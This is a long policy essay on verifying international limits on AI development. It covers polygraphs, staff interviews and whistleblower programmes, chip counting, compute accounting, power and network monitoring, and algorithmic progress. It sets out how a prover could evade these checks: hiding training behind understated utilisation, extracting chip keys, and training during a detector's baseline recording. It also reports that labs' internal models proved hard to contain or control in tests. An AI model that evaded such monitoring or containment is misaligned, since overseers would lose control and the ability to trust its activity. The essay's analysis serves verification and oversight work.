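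The employer may also care less about errors than a verifier would. With a test that flags 80% of liars and 16% of truthful people, about 5 of the 29 innocent employees would fail. A verifier couldn't fairly accuse anyone on this evidence, since someone who failed would have only about a 15% chance of being the whistleblower. But an employer willing to punish innocent people could remove everyone who failed, and would have an 80% chance of getting rid of the whistleblower.

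The Pentagon's experience suggests that polygraph tests often fail to identify leakers, but the prospect of a test could still discourage people from reporting anything. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, argued that the Pentagon's plan for random tests seemed aimed more at loyalty than at foreign spies, and would intimidate staff. A former senior defence official thought there "may be some goodness" in random testing but also saw it as an attempt to frighten people. If one employee's report, backed by documents, is worth more to a verifier than hundreds of polygraph results, a testing programme that discourages such reports could easily do more harm than good.

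### The case against a lie detector that works

A more accurate test might not solve these problems, because it could also be abused. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend one for that reason. They also leave it off their list of research priorities, which excludes anything "highly abusable". More generally, they warn that verification without enough restraint could concentrate information and power.

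The polygraph's unreliability partly protects the people who have to take it. An FBI employee who privately dislikes the director can deny it and may pass, and if he fails, he can say that the test is often wrong. A reliable lie detector would remove both defences. A ruler could regularly ask every general whether he was loyal, and every soldier whether he would fire on protesters if ordered to. People couldn't safely refuse either, because refusing a test known to be reliable looks like an admission.

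A serious argument for a reliable test is that it could clear people who have no other way to prove their innocence. In 2003, for example, a test that both sides trusted might have given more weight to Iraqi scientists' truthful statements that their country had no banned weapons. Wen Ho Lee spent about nine months in jail before his plea, mostly in solitary confinement. A reliable test might have quickly settled whether he was a spy.

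A reliable test might also bind leaders, as Ralph Gerard hoped in 1961. It might reduce the pressure on junior staff too, because a verifier who could question the person in charge would rely less on whistleblowers.

The recent American cases give reason to doubt that leaders would submit to such a test. Gottumukkala did take a lie test, but the government suspended the people who had arranged it. Patel could reportedly exempt his own deputy, and an adviser with access to the White House could get a testing programme stopped. The officials had a better excuse than they would with a perfect test, because the one in use was unreliable, but a more accurate test wouldn't change who has the authority to waive it.

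Much would therefore depend on who controlled the test. The verifier would have little reason to believe the results if the prover ran it. A rival state's examiners could use the sessions to look for military secrets, or for officials to recruit as spies. Baker and colleagues observe that a third party might be easier for the prover to trust, but would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. One compromise they suggest is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. If such an office used a lie test, both sides could also agree on the questions in advance and watch each session.

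These rules could prevent much of the abuse by the verifier, but they wouldn't stop a government from using the same technology on its own people after the examiners left. A power meter on a data centre is much harder to misuse in this way, because it can't reveal which employees dislike the president. Given how governments have used even the unreliable polygraph, Baker and colleagues are probably right not to recommend a better lie detector.

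Their restraint may not prevent the development of a reliable lie test, since governments have other reasons to want one, such as vetting their own staff. If one appeared, an AI agreement would need to forbid the parties from asking employees whether they had spoken to the verifier. Compliance with that rule would be hard to verify, because a government could include the question in a routine security test.

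## Interviews and whistleblower programmes for AI agreements

A verifier can question people without a lie detector, but it needs to meet them where their employer can't listen and ask about things they know. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could do this with AI staff, combining interviews and whistleblowing in the same meeting so the employer shouldn't be able to tell whether an employee reported anything.

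### A meeting that everyone attends

An engineer in a closed country who knows that her laboratory is training a model at an undeclared site could send the verifier an encrypted message. But encryption only protects the message on its way between two devices, so it wouldn't help if there were a camera above her desk or if the state had tampered with her laptop. Baker and colleagues think she would be safer reporting in person, in a building that the verifier secures, such as a small office near the laboratory.

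If only whistleblowers attended interviews, their employer could identify them by watching who went. The agreement would therefore require the laboratory to send its relevant staff regularly. Every interview would last the same amount of time, whether the employee reported a hidden cluster or had nothing to say.

The two sides would agree in advance on what the interviewer may ask. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and add whatever the verifier needs to look into it, such as an address, but couldn't hand over the laboratory's models, data or code. The laboratory could ask its staff afterwards whether the interviewer had kept to the rules. That would restrain the verifier, but it would also give a hostile employer an excuse to ask what else employees had said.

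Keeping an engineer's interview answers secret isn't enough to protect her. If the verifier demands to inspect a converted smelter a week after five engineers visited its office, the laboratory can guess that one of them talked. The verifier would probably have to wait, or find another reason to inspect the site.

The workload seems modest for one laboratory. Half an hour every three months with each of 300 employees comes to 600 hours a year, which a single interviewer could manage. Suppliers are much bigger. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the same schedule would take 200,000 hours a year at each. Baker and colleagues propose inviting mainly the most relevant staff. People who aren't closely watched could use anonymous online channels instead.

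### Letting staff check the declaration

An engineer may see a violation without recognising it, as the operators at Oak Ridge did. If she spent December training a model on a cluster that her laboratory told the verifier was serving customers, she could expose the lie, but she has probably never seen the declaration.

Baker and colleagues suggest a low-tech way to show it to her without showing it to the verifier:

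1. The laboratory copies the relevant files, such as training code and a record of how it divided its computing power between projects, onto an ordinary computer.
2. The verifier takes a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. This lets it check that the laboratory has made the same declaration elsewhere.
3. The engineer reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see her screen or keyboard.
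4. She tells the interviewer whether the declaration matches what she knows.

This should work fairly well for detecting false descriptions of declared work. It is less good at revealing omissions, because an engineer at a hidden cluster would have to read the whole list of sites to notice that hers was missing, and the laboratory won't want to show that list to every engineer. The interviewer could instead ask her for a fact such as where she works and check it against the declaration. But this reveals a little more to the verifier, and some locations are secret for legitimate reasons.

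### Which employees would know

Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about each kind of violation:

| Violation | Who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| A false description of declared work | Researchers and engineers who did the work |
| Undeclared work on a declared cluster | Researchers and engineers who did it, or whose legitimate work the laboratory altered to hide it; staff who manage the cluster |
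| A hidden cluster | All of these kinds of staff, plus builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

In all three cases, the officials who ordered the violation would also know, as would anyone who tampered with the monitoring equipment. Few people may have the skills to tamper with it. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that were very good at attacking hardware. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each of them a chance to talk.

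A hidden cluster has the most potential witnesses, which is useful because checks on declared clusters can't find it. Trying to hide it better can add more witnesses. For example, a state could put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but it might then need one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and that company's staff would know about it.

The papers for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, from 2023 and 2024, give a rough idea of how many people a large training run needs. They name between 287 contributors (GPT-4) and 1,254 (Gemini), but Baker and colleagues counted only 85 "core" contributors to GPT-4, 222 to Llama 3 and 712 to Gemini. The companies defined these terms differently, and the GPT-4 count leaves out Microsoft, which helped to build the computers. The figures are also old, and AI systems now do much of the work. Even in 2025, David Luan, then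 head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model.

The number matters a great deal. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in any given year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one report is then:

| People who know | Within six weeks | Within a year | Within 14 years |
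|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 75% |
| 85 | 5% | 35% | Over 99% |
| 287 | 15% | 76% | Over 99% |

Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks long. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed a slowdown of roughly fourteen years to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). So whistleblowers are much better suited to checking a long agreement than a short pause, although a report in the tenth year might come too late to stop anything.

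The table treats people as independent, so it is probably too optimistic about secret state programmes.

### Rewards, asylum and the treaty drafts

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class whistleblowing as a method that a state can encourage without the other side's permission. Potential informants include employees, contractors and local residents. But a government might stop its people from contacting a verifier, so they also suggest regular in-person meetings, which would need that government's permission. Inspectors visiting an AI developer would also interview key staff about security concerns. Wasil and colleagues expect a violator to respond by working in secret with a smaller organisation, or by moving the work to a body that isn't registered as an AI developer.

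They, like Baker and colleagues, cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a precedent for paying informants. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. In one case, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, and they shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

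The SEC's whistleblower programme shows that large rewards can be practical, but an AI verifier would be in a weaker position. The SEC can make the guilty company pay, but a verifier probably couldn't fine a major power, so it would need another source of money. Its informants would also have less protection than a banker who can turn to the courts after reporting her employer, since an engineer who reports her government may have to leave the country.

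Baker and colleagues therefore list asylum among the possible incentives. But an engineer who asks for asylum identifies herself at once, so equal-length meetings no longer protect her.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year and likely to be effective. One reason is that an employee can say whether her laboratory is really following a loosely worded safety commitment, whereas many technical methods can check only narrow claims about a model. The paper proposes holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. Precedent and speed are good reasons to start with these methods, but a state that sets up a programme quickly may still fail to get the right people to talk.

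Scher works at MIRI, which has since drafted a treaty. According to MIRI's summary of May 2026, the treaty's fifteen articles would ban signatories from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. To find clusters, governments could interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and whistleblower protections would help to reveal new clusters.

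According to the draft, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, while those of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Witnesses are therefore most needed for small clusters, but the fewest people would know about these. A set of 16 chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and two or three people could probably run it.

The treaty would also ban some research. *Article IX*, in a version of the text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, lists three possible ways to verify this ban. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work on closely related ones, track where those researchers live and work, and place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, conceded that verifying the research ban "looks pretty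 hard" and was one of the plan's weak points.

Tracking researchers could also undermine the interviews. A government that must help inspectors track its scientists' movements has a publicly acceptable reason to track them itself, and would more easily notice which of them had met a foreigner.

### What a government could do about it

Harack and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes would fail where a state has most reason to cheat. An interview reveals a violation only if the person knows about it and wants to tell, and the prover can influence both. It can keep witnesses away, choose loyal staff, and privately threaten people and their families. An agreement could oblige staff to tell the truth, but this would give the verifier little reason to believe them.

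The threat can work even if the verifier never leaks a name. Staff only have to believe that their government would find out who talked, or that it would punish the whole group. The verifier can't rule out such threats, because no state can prove that it hasn't made them in secret.

Harack and colleagues also object that a state with real secrets would refuse such measures. An interview can drift into matters unrelated to the agreement, and a whistleblower who defects can reveal everything she knows. They conclude that in a high-stakes agreement, no state would accept interviews thorough enough to be reliable.

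At the extreme, a whistleblower programme could limit each employee to a single yes or no about whether they know of a violation. Employees would answer alone in a neutral building, and both sides would learn only the totals. This would protect military secrets about as well as any scheme could. But if 1% of staff with nothing to report said yes out of confusion or spite, a compliant laboratory with 300 employees would produce about three such answers, as many as a laboratory with three real whistleblowers and no false reports. The verifier also couldn't check the answers, because they would include no details to investigate, such as an address or an invoice.

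Harack and colleagues also discuss using AI to monitor key staff continuously. The prover would still have to show that nobody else could break the rules, and the records would be an extremely valuable target for spies.

They do accept interviews when the stakes are low. If a prover has little reason to put great effort into cheating, interviewing people across an organisation could make the verifier fairly certain that the prover is complying. They also expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in relatively open areas, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects.

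### Where the two reports differ

Baker and colleagues accept much of this. They agree, for example, that a prover might divide up the work so well, and choose such loyal people, that every accomplice lies. Miles Brundage contributed to both groups' reports.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than Harack and colleagues that a state would consent to interviews. They think that a state may see a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, unlike spying, and that narrow questions could protect its secrets. The history of arms control gives more support to Harack and colleagues' doubts. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows interviews only with a government representative present, and Iraq accepted private interviews only under the threat of war. But neither case involved a procedure as restrictive as the one Baker and colleagues propose, so a state might accept theirs.

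The reports also differ in the violations they cover. Baker and colleagues consider AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Work on that scale has usually involved hundreds of people. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power they need. Under those assumptions, a violation could involve far fewer people, which would make interviews less useful.

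Harack and colleagues are probably right that a verifier shouldn't rely on testimony to rule out a secret military programme, but interviews are still worth including in an agreement. They are inexpensive, and a state that expects them has to keep a secret project small and exclude anyone it doesn't trust, including some of its best engineers. This would slow the project down even if nobody revealed it.

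### Scanning researchers' brains

A verifier could try to test whether staff are lying in interviews. One proposal is to use brain scans on researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The researchers would have to say whether they are spies, and whether they would respect democratic values if the technology gave them great power. The proposal relies on the claim that modern scans can detect lies with at least 99% accuracy, and cites the company No Lie MRI.

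The published evidence doesn't come close to supporting that figure. In the mock sabotage experiment by Kozel and colleagues, the scans wrongly flagged two-thirds of the innocent people, and only 58% of all classifications were correct. In another experiment, simple countermeasures defeated most of the scans. Researchers would need about 300 tests in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a test's error rate is below 1%, and the fMRI experiments described earlier tested only a few dozen people each.

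Even a 99% accurate scan would struggle to single out one spy among 1,000 researchers, because it would probably flag the spy along with about 10 innocent people. According to the proposal, investigators could look more closely at anyone who seems suspicious, and a less accurate test would still help. Following up would be reasonable with 11 suspects, but the error rate from the sabotage experiment would produce more than 660.

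The question about democratic values also asks for a prediction, which even a perfect lie test couldn't check.

### What AI employees have disclosed

No agreement yet limits frontier AI, so nobody could have reported a violation of one. But several employees of American laboratories spoke out in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

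In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

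These cases are good evidence that some people at American laboratories will speak up without a formal programme, a reward or a promise of asylum. But much of what they disclosed was opinion, and an inspector can do little to verify the claim that a culture is broken. The report of powerful unreleased models would be more useful, because an inspector could ask to see the models and the test results. Coxon and Robinson also became less useful as future witnesses when they resigned, since they could no longer see what their employers were doing.

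The American cases tell us much less about closed societies. Coxon and Robinson criticised private companies, in a country where the press could report what they said and other employers could hire them. An engineer in a secret state programme would be accusing her own government. Some people in that position do talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik did about Soviet biological weapons, but he did so about fifteen years after the programme began. The American cases are also weak evidence about secret programmes in the United States, which did not tell most of the people building the atomic bomb what they were making.

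Silence therefore means different things in different places. Suppose that a violation would lead to a public disclosure within a year 60% of the time in an open society and 5% of the time in a closed one, and that the verifier starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a violation. A year of silence would lower that to about 4% in the open society, but only to 9.5% in the closed one. (These figures are invented.)

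This could make an agreement between the United States and China lopsided. Whatever the agreement said, China would learn a lot about American laboratories from the newspapers, while the United States would learn little about Chinese ones that way. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to insist on regular private meetings with Chinese staff, and Chinese negotiators would have less reason to want meetings in return.

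### The law in California, the EU and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would not cover most of the people who might notice a hidden cluster. A data-centre technician would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

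The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group that includes contractors and former staff as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. But the directive doesn't cover classified information, and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

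China appears to have no whistleblower law specifically for AI. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential. In 2019 the central government also told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations. These rules encourage people to report companies to the state, but they don't help someone who wants to report the state to a foreign inspector. Giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment.

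American and European laws also mainly cover reports to domestic authorities. California's act protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but doesn't mention an international verifier. An engineer who told such a verifier about a secret government project could face prosecution in the United States as well. An AI agreement would therefore have to require each party to legalise such reports. The verifier could easily check that a government had passed the law, but not whether it had privately told its engineers not to use it.

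## What chips, power use and records can show

A government that frightens its engineers into silence still has to buy, house, power and cool the chips they use. A verifier can count those chips, measure the electricity they draw, and check the records of their work against one another. These checks do not depend on an employee's courage, although the prover can falsify records and tamper with equipment.

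### Why chips are easier to account for

Baker and colleagues base their scheme on chips because chips are easier to track than the other things an AI developer needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. AI chips are specialised, and thousands of them need a building with a large power supply and cooling. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, so a verifier can watch a few factories. There is no comparable bottleneck for engineers, who can change jobs, work remotely or officially belong to another organisation.

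Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a hidden project might use many small data centres, none of which stands out.

The closest precedent is the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a nuclear facility lists every item of material it holds, with its quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as trade data and news reports. An AI counterpart would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

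Highly enriched uranium is itself evidence that somebody enriched it, but a chip looks the same whether it has been used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. A verifier therefore has to find out both where the chips are and what they have been used for.

### Counting chips and locating them

To count chips, a verifier starts with production and sales records and the prover's own declaration. Inspectors then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This gives the verifier an upper limit on how many chips could be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this process could start immediately if states let the inspectors in.

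A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow this down. This relies on each chip proving its identity with a secret digital key. But MIRI explains that current chips aren't secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

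Chips that have already disappeared are a bigger problem. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. An agreement that began today would have to rely largely on China to declare those chips, and the Chinese government may not have a full list of them either. Tracking new chips from the factory would make the missing ones less important over time, as they wear out and become outdated.

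### Compute accounting

Once a verifier knows how many chips a company has, it can estimate how much work they could have done:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. Utilisation is below 100% in practice, partly because chips wait for data and for each other.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the verifier wants to account for their use over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). At full speed, the chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The company reports 40% utilisation, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The customer service and small experiments it declares add up to exactly this amount, so all the operations seem to be accounted for.

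But the company may have better engineers than it admits. If it could really achieve 50%, the declared work would take only 72 days, and the whole cluster would be free for the other 18:

| Utilisation the company can really achieve | Days left after the declared work | Operations it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 42% | 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 10 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

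Each percentage point of utilisation represents 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The verifier therefore has to know the achievable utilisation to within about 13 points to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, and to within about 1.3 points, which is much harder, to rule out a run of 10²⁵. A company that does more legitimate work can more easily hide a run of a given size. With a million chips, even ruling out 10²⁶ requires an error of no more than 1.3 points.

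The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how fast the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

A less ambitious version of compute accounting checks how a company divides its chips between different kinds of work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and chip-hours of every job it runs and publish the totals. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but not to rule out a single hidden run, since 6% of a million chips is 60,000 chips.

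Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and outside evaluators embedded at the company are meant to monitor such figures.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Compute accounting assumes that the declared work happened. The verifier can check this by repeating some of the work. The prover keeps the code, data and intermediate results from each job. The verifier picks segments at random, reruns each one from its starting point, and checks that it gets the recorded result.

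Checking a record doesn't require repeating much of the computation. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. This is true whether the record has 1,000 segments or 100,000, so dividing it into shorter segments reduces the computation needed for the check. But if only one segment in 1,000 is false, a sample of 60 will include no false segments 94% of the time.

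The main difficulty is where to do the re-running. The code and data are among the prover's most valuable secrets, so it won't send them to a rival's computers, and the verifier won't trust a result from the prover's own. Baker and colleagues suggest building a small cluster that both sides can inspect and guard. It could take in a lot of information but release little more than a pass or a fail. Nobody has yet built one that rival states trust. Researchers also need better ways to recognise declared work designed to pass the check.

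Cryptography might eventually replace part of this process. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular response. It could help show that a company was using its chips to serve customers with the model it had declared. However, a proof about one response doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time.

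### What a power meter can and can't rule out

Every operation uses some energy, so a meter on the power supply gives the verifier a measurement that doesn't pass through the prover's software. If each operation used the same known amount of energy *r*, and cooling and idle chips used *E*₀, the total energy *E* would reveal the number of operations *C*:

*C* = (*E* − *E*₀) / *r*

In practice *r* varies a great deal with the kind of calculation, and the prover chooses the calculations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work. This is a cautious upper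 bound, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

When they assumed that the verifier could also run extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell sharply to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the 100,000 chips in the example above, the verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 4 × 10²⁵.

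A verifier can also use the pattern of a chip's current, instead of the total, to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model. A program trained on these recordings of permitted activity raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. In a later test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

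This is much better than any lie test has done, but the base rate is a problem here too. At that false-alarm rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at the same time. This would work well if false alarms on different chips were independent, but less well after a software update that changed the power use of every chip at once, much as a hostile news report might raise the polygraph scores of a whole laboratory.

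The method also depends on the prover being honest while the verifier makes the first recordings. If the prover secretly trained a model then, the program could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Kimpson tested a single chip with a small model, so the results may not hold for a whole data centre.

### Watching the network and using the chips' own security

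When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data about how to adjust it, and a network tap would sample this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would do this for a whole cluster in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic, and researchers also need a reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a cluster did only what its owner declared. The proposal does not cover finding undeclared chips.

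A simpler option is to limit the speed of network connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking a group of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The verifier would need physical access to the equipment but no access to code.

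The most detailed evidence could come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties agree on a program, feed it encrypted data and see only the result. Several companies already sell chips with versions of both features. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to test a model privately in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

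Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. A state that has the chips in its own building can spend months trying. It may also suspect that a foreign manufacturer has hidden something in them. To rule this out, engineers would need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, which is another open problem. Existing chips that turned out to be insecure might need replacing.

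### How close these checks are to use

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that they could after five years of serious effort, and probably within a few years. States would need to install purpose-built devices in data centres and set up at least one data centre that both sides had verified. The forecast already assumes difficult technical and political conditions, but its timeline starts only once someone funds the work.

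More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss methods such as re-running work and measuring power, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a smaller workshop, where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first design. The prover would declare its work, and the verifier would check it with devices added to existing data centres and a secure cluster that would let out very little information. The field was still tiny and short of money, and hardly anyone in mainland China was working on verification for treaties. That matters because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust equipment that their own engineers haven't helped to design or test.

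*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the methods that work now are of limited use for a treaty, and that most of those that would suit one still need research. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, they could switch the data centres back on for permitted work, which would make a pause far less expensive.

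### The same capability needs fewer chips every year

All these methods count chips or operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on hardware.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *S* for each model and assumed that

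*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much the score rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same score with *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times fewer operations. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and the rise in *b* at 0.297 a year, which gives about 6. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because *k* comes from only three families of models.

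At a sixfold reduction each year, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match the best model initially permitted with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. A run just below the limit would then produce a model that would initially have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep the same limit on capability, the parties would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

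The thresholds that governments and researchers have suggested vary widely. In 2023 the US government began requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule it has since dropped. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At sixfold a year, progress would cover that thousandfold difference in less than four years.

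Algorithmic progress also makes violations harder to find. A training run that needed 10,000 chips for 90 days would need about 280 chips after two years and 46 after three. By the estimates in MIRI's draft treaty, the cluster would shrink from a size that is probably easy to find to one that is quite difficult to find. There would also be fewer possible witnesses.

The objection applies less to a state that wants to overtake its rivals, because it needs to do more than match an old model and would still benefit from as many chips as it could hide. A limit might also slow algorithmic progress, especially if it covered the large experiments that researchers use to test new methods. But Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They think verification should mainly provide time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences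 against them.

Another response is to limit capability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss limit wouldn't get looser as algorithms improved. However, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company could keep improving its models at that stage. The verifier would also have to know that the company wasn't withholding a better model, which brings back the problem of hidden training.

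### Which limits leave physical traces

Violations of a cap on owned computing power leave the clearest traces, because chips are physical objects. Inspectors could start counting chips now, and their biggest problem would be chips that are already unaccounted for.

A threshold on training runs is harder to check. Large runs use a lot of power and produce distinctive network traffic, but so do permitted runs just below the threshold. The verifier has to measure the size of each run, and errors of a few percentage points can matter.

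How hard a pause is to verify depends largely on what the parties are still allowed to do. If they stop all training but keep serving customers, any sign of training is a violation, so the verifier has to recognise training but not measure it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach and warns against relying on it too heavily. Checking the size of training runs is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. Anthropic's delay is a difficult case because it stops the pretraining of one model while smaller-scale research continues on similar chips. If the parties shut their data centres completely, a power meter or even a satellite could provide good evidence that the declared ones were off.

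Violations of a research ban leave the fewest traces. An engineer who tries out a forbidden training method on a few dozen chips uses the same equipment and about the same power as a colleague doing permitted work. Even with complete records, it can be hard to say which research is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the work that makes AI more capable and concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and mostly ignore activities that need little computation. This approach is sensible for slowing a company down, but a ban on a particular idea has to cover small experiments, because they may be the first to show that the idea works.

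Code, emails and laboratory notes could still reveal forbidden research, but the prover controls them and could keep the project out of its official files. Testimony matters most for a limit on research, because the verifier would depend mainly on the researchers themselves.

### Using each kind of evidence to direct the other

For large projects, a verifier can use what it learns from machines to decide whom to question. Suppose power and network records show that a cluster was used heavily for 18 days in December, and the declared work doesn't explain that use. Under the steps Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings, the verifier first asks the company to explain. The company says that a cooling failure corrupted some results and that it had to repeat the work.

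The verifier can now question the cluster's technicians separately about when the cooling failed, which parts they replaced and which jobs they restarted. It can compare their answers with each other and with the supplier's invoices. If they all agree, the inquiry can end. If they don't, the verifier can re-run a larger sample of the cluster's December work before considering harsher steps, such as a temporary shutdown.

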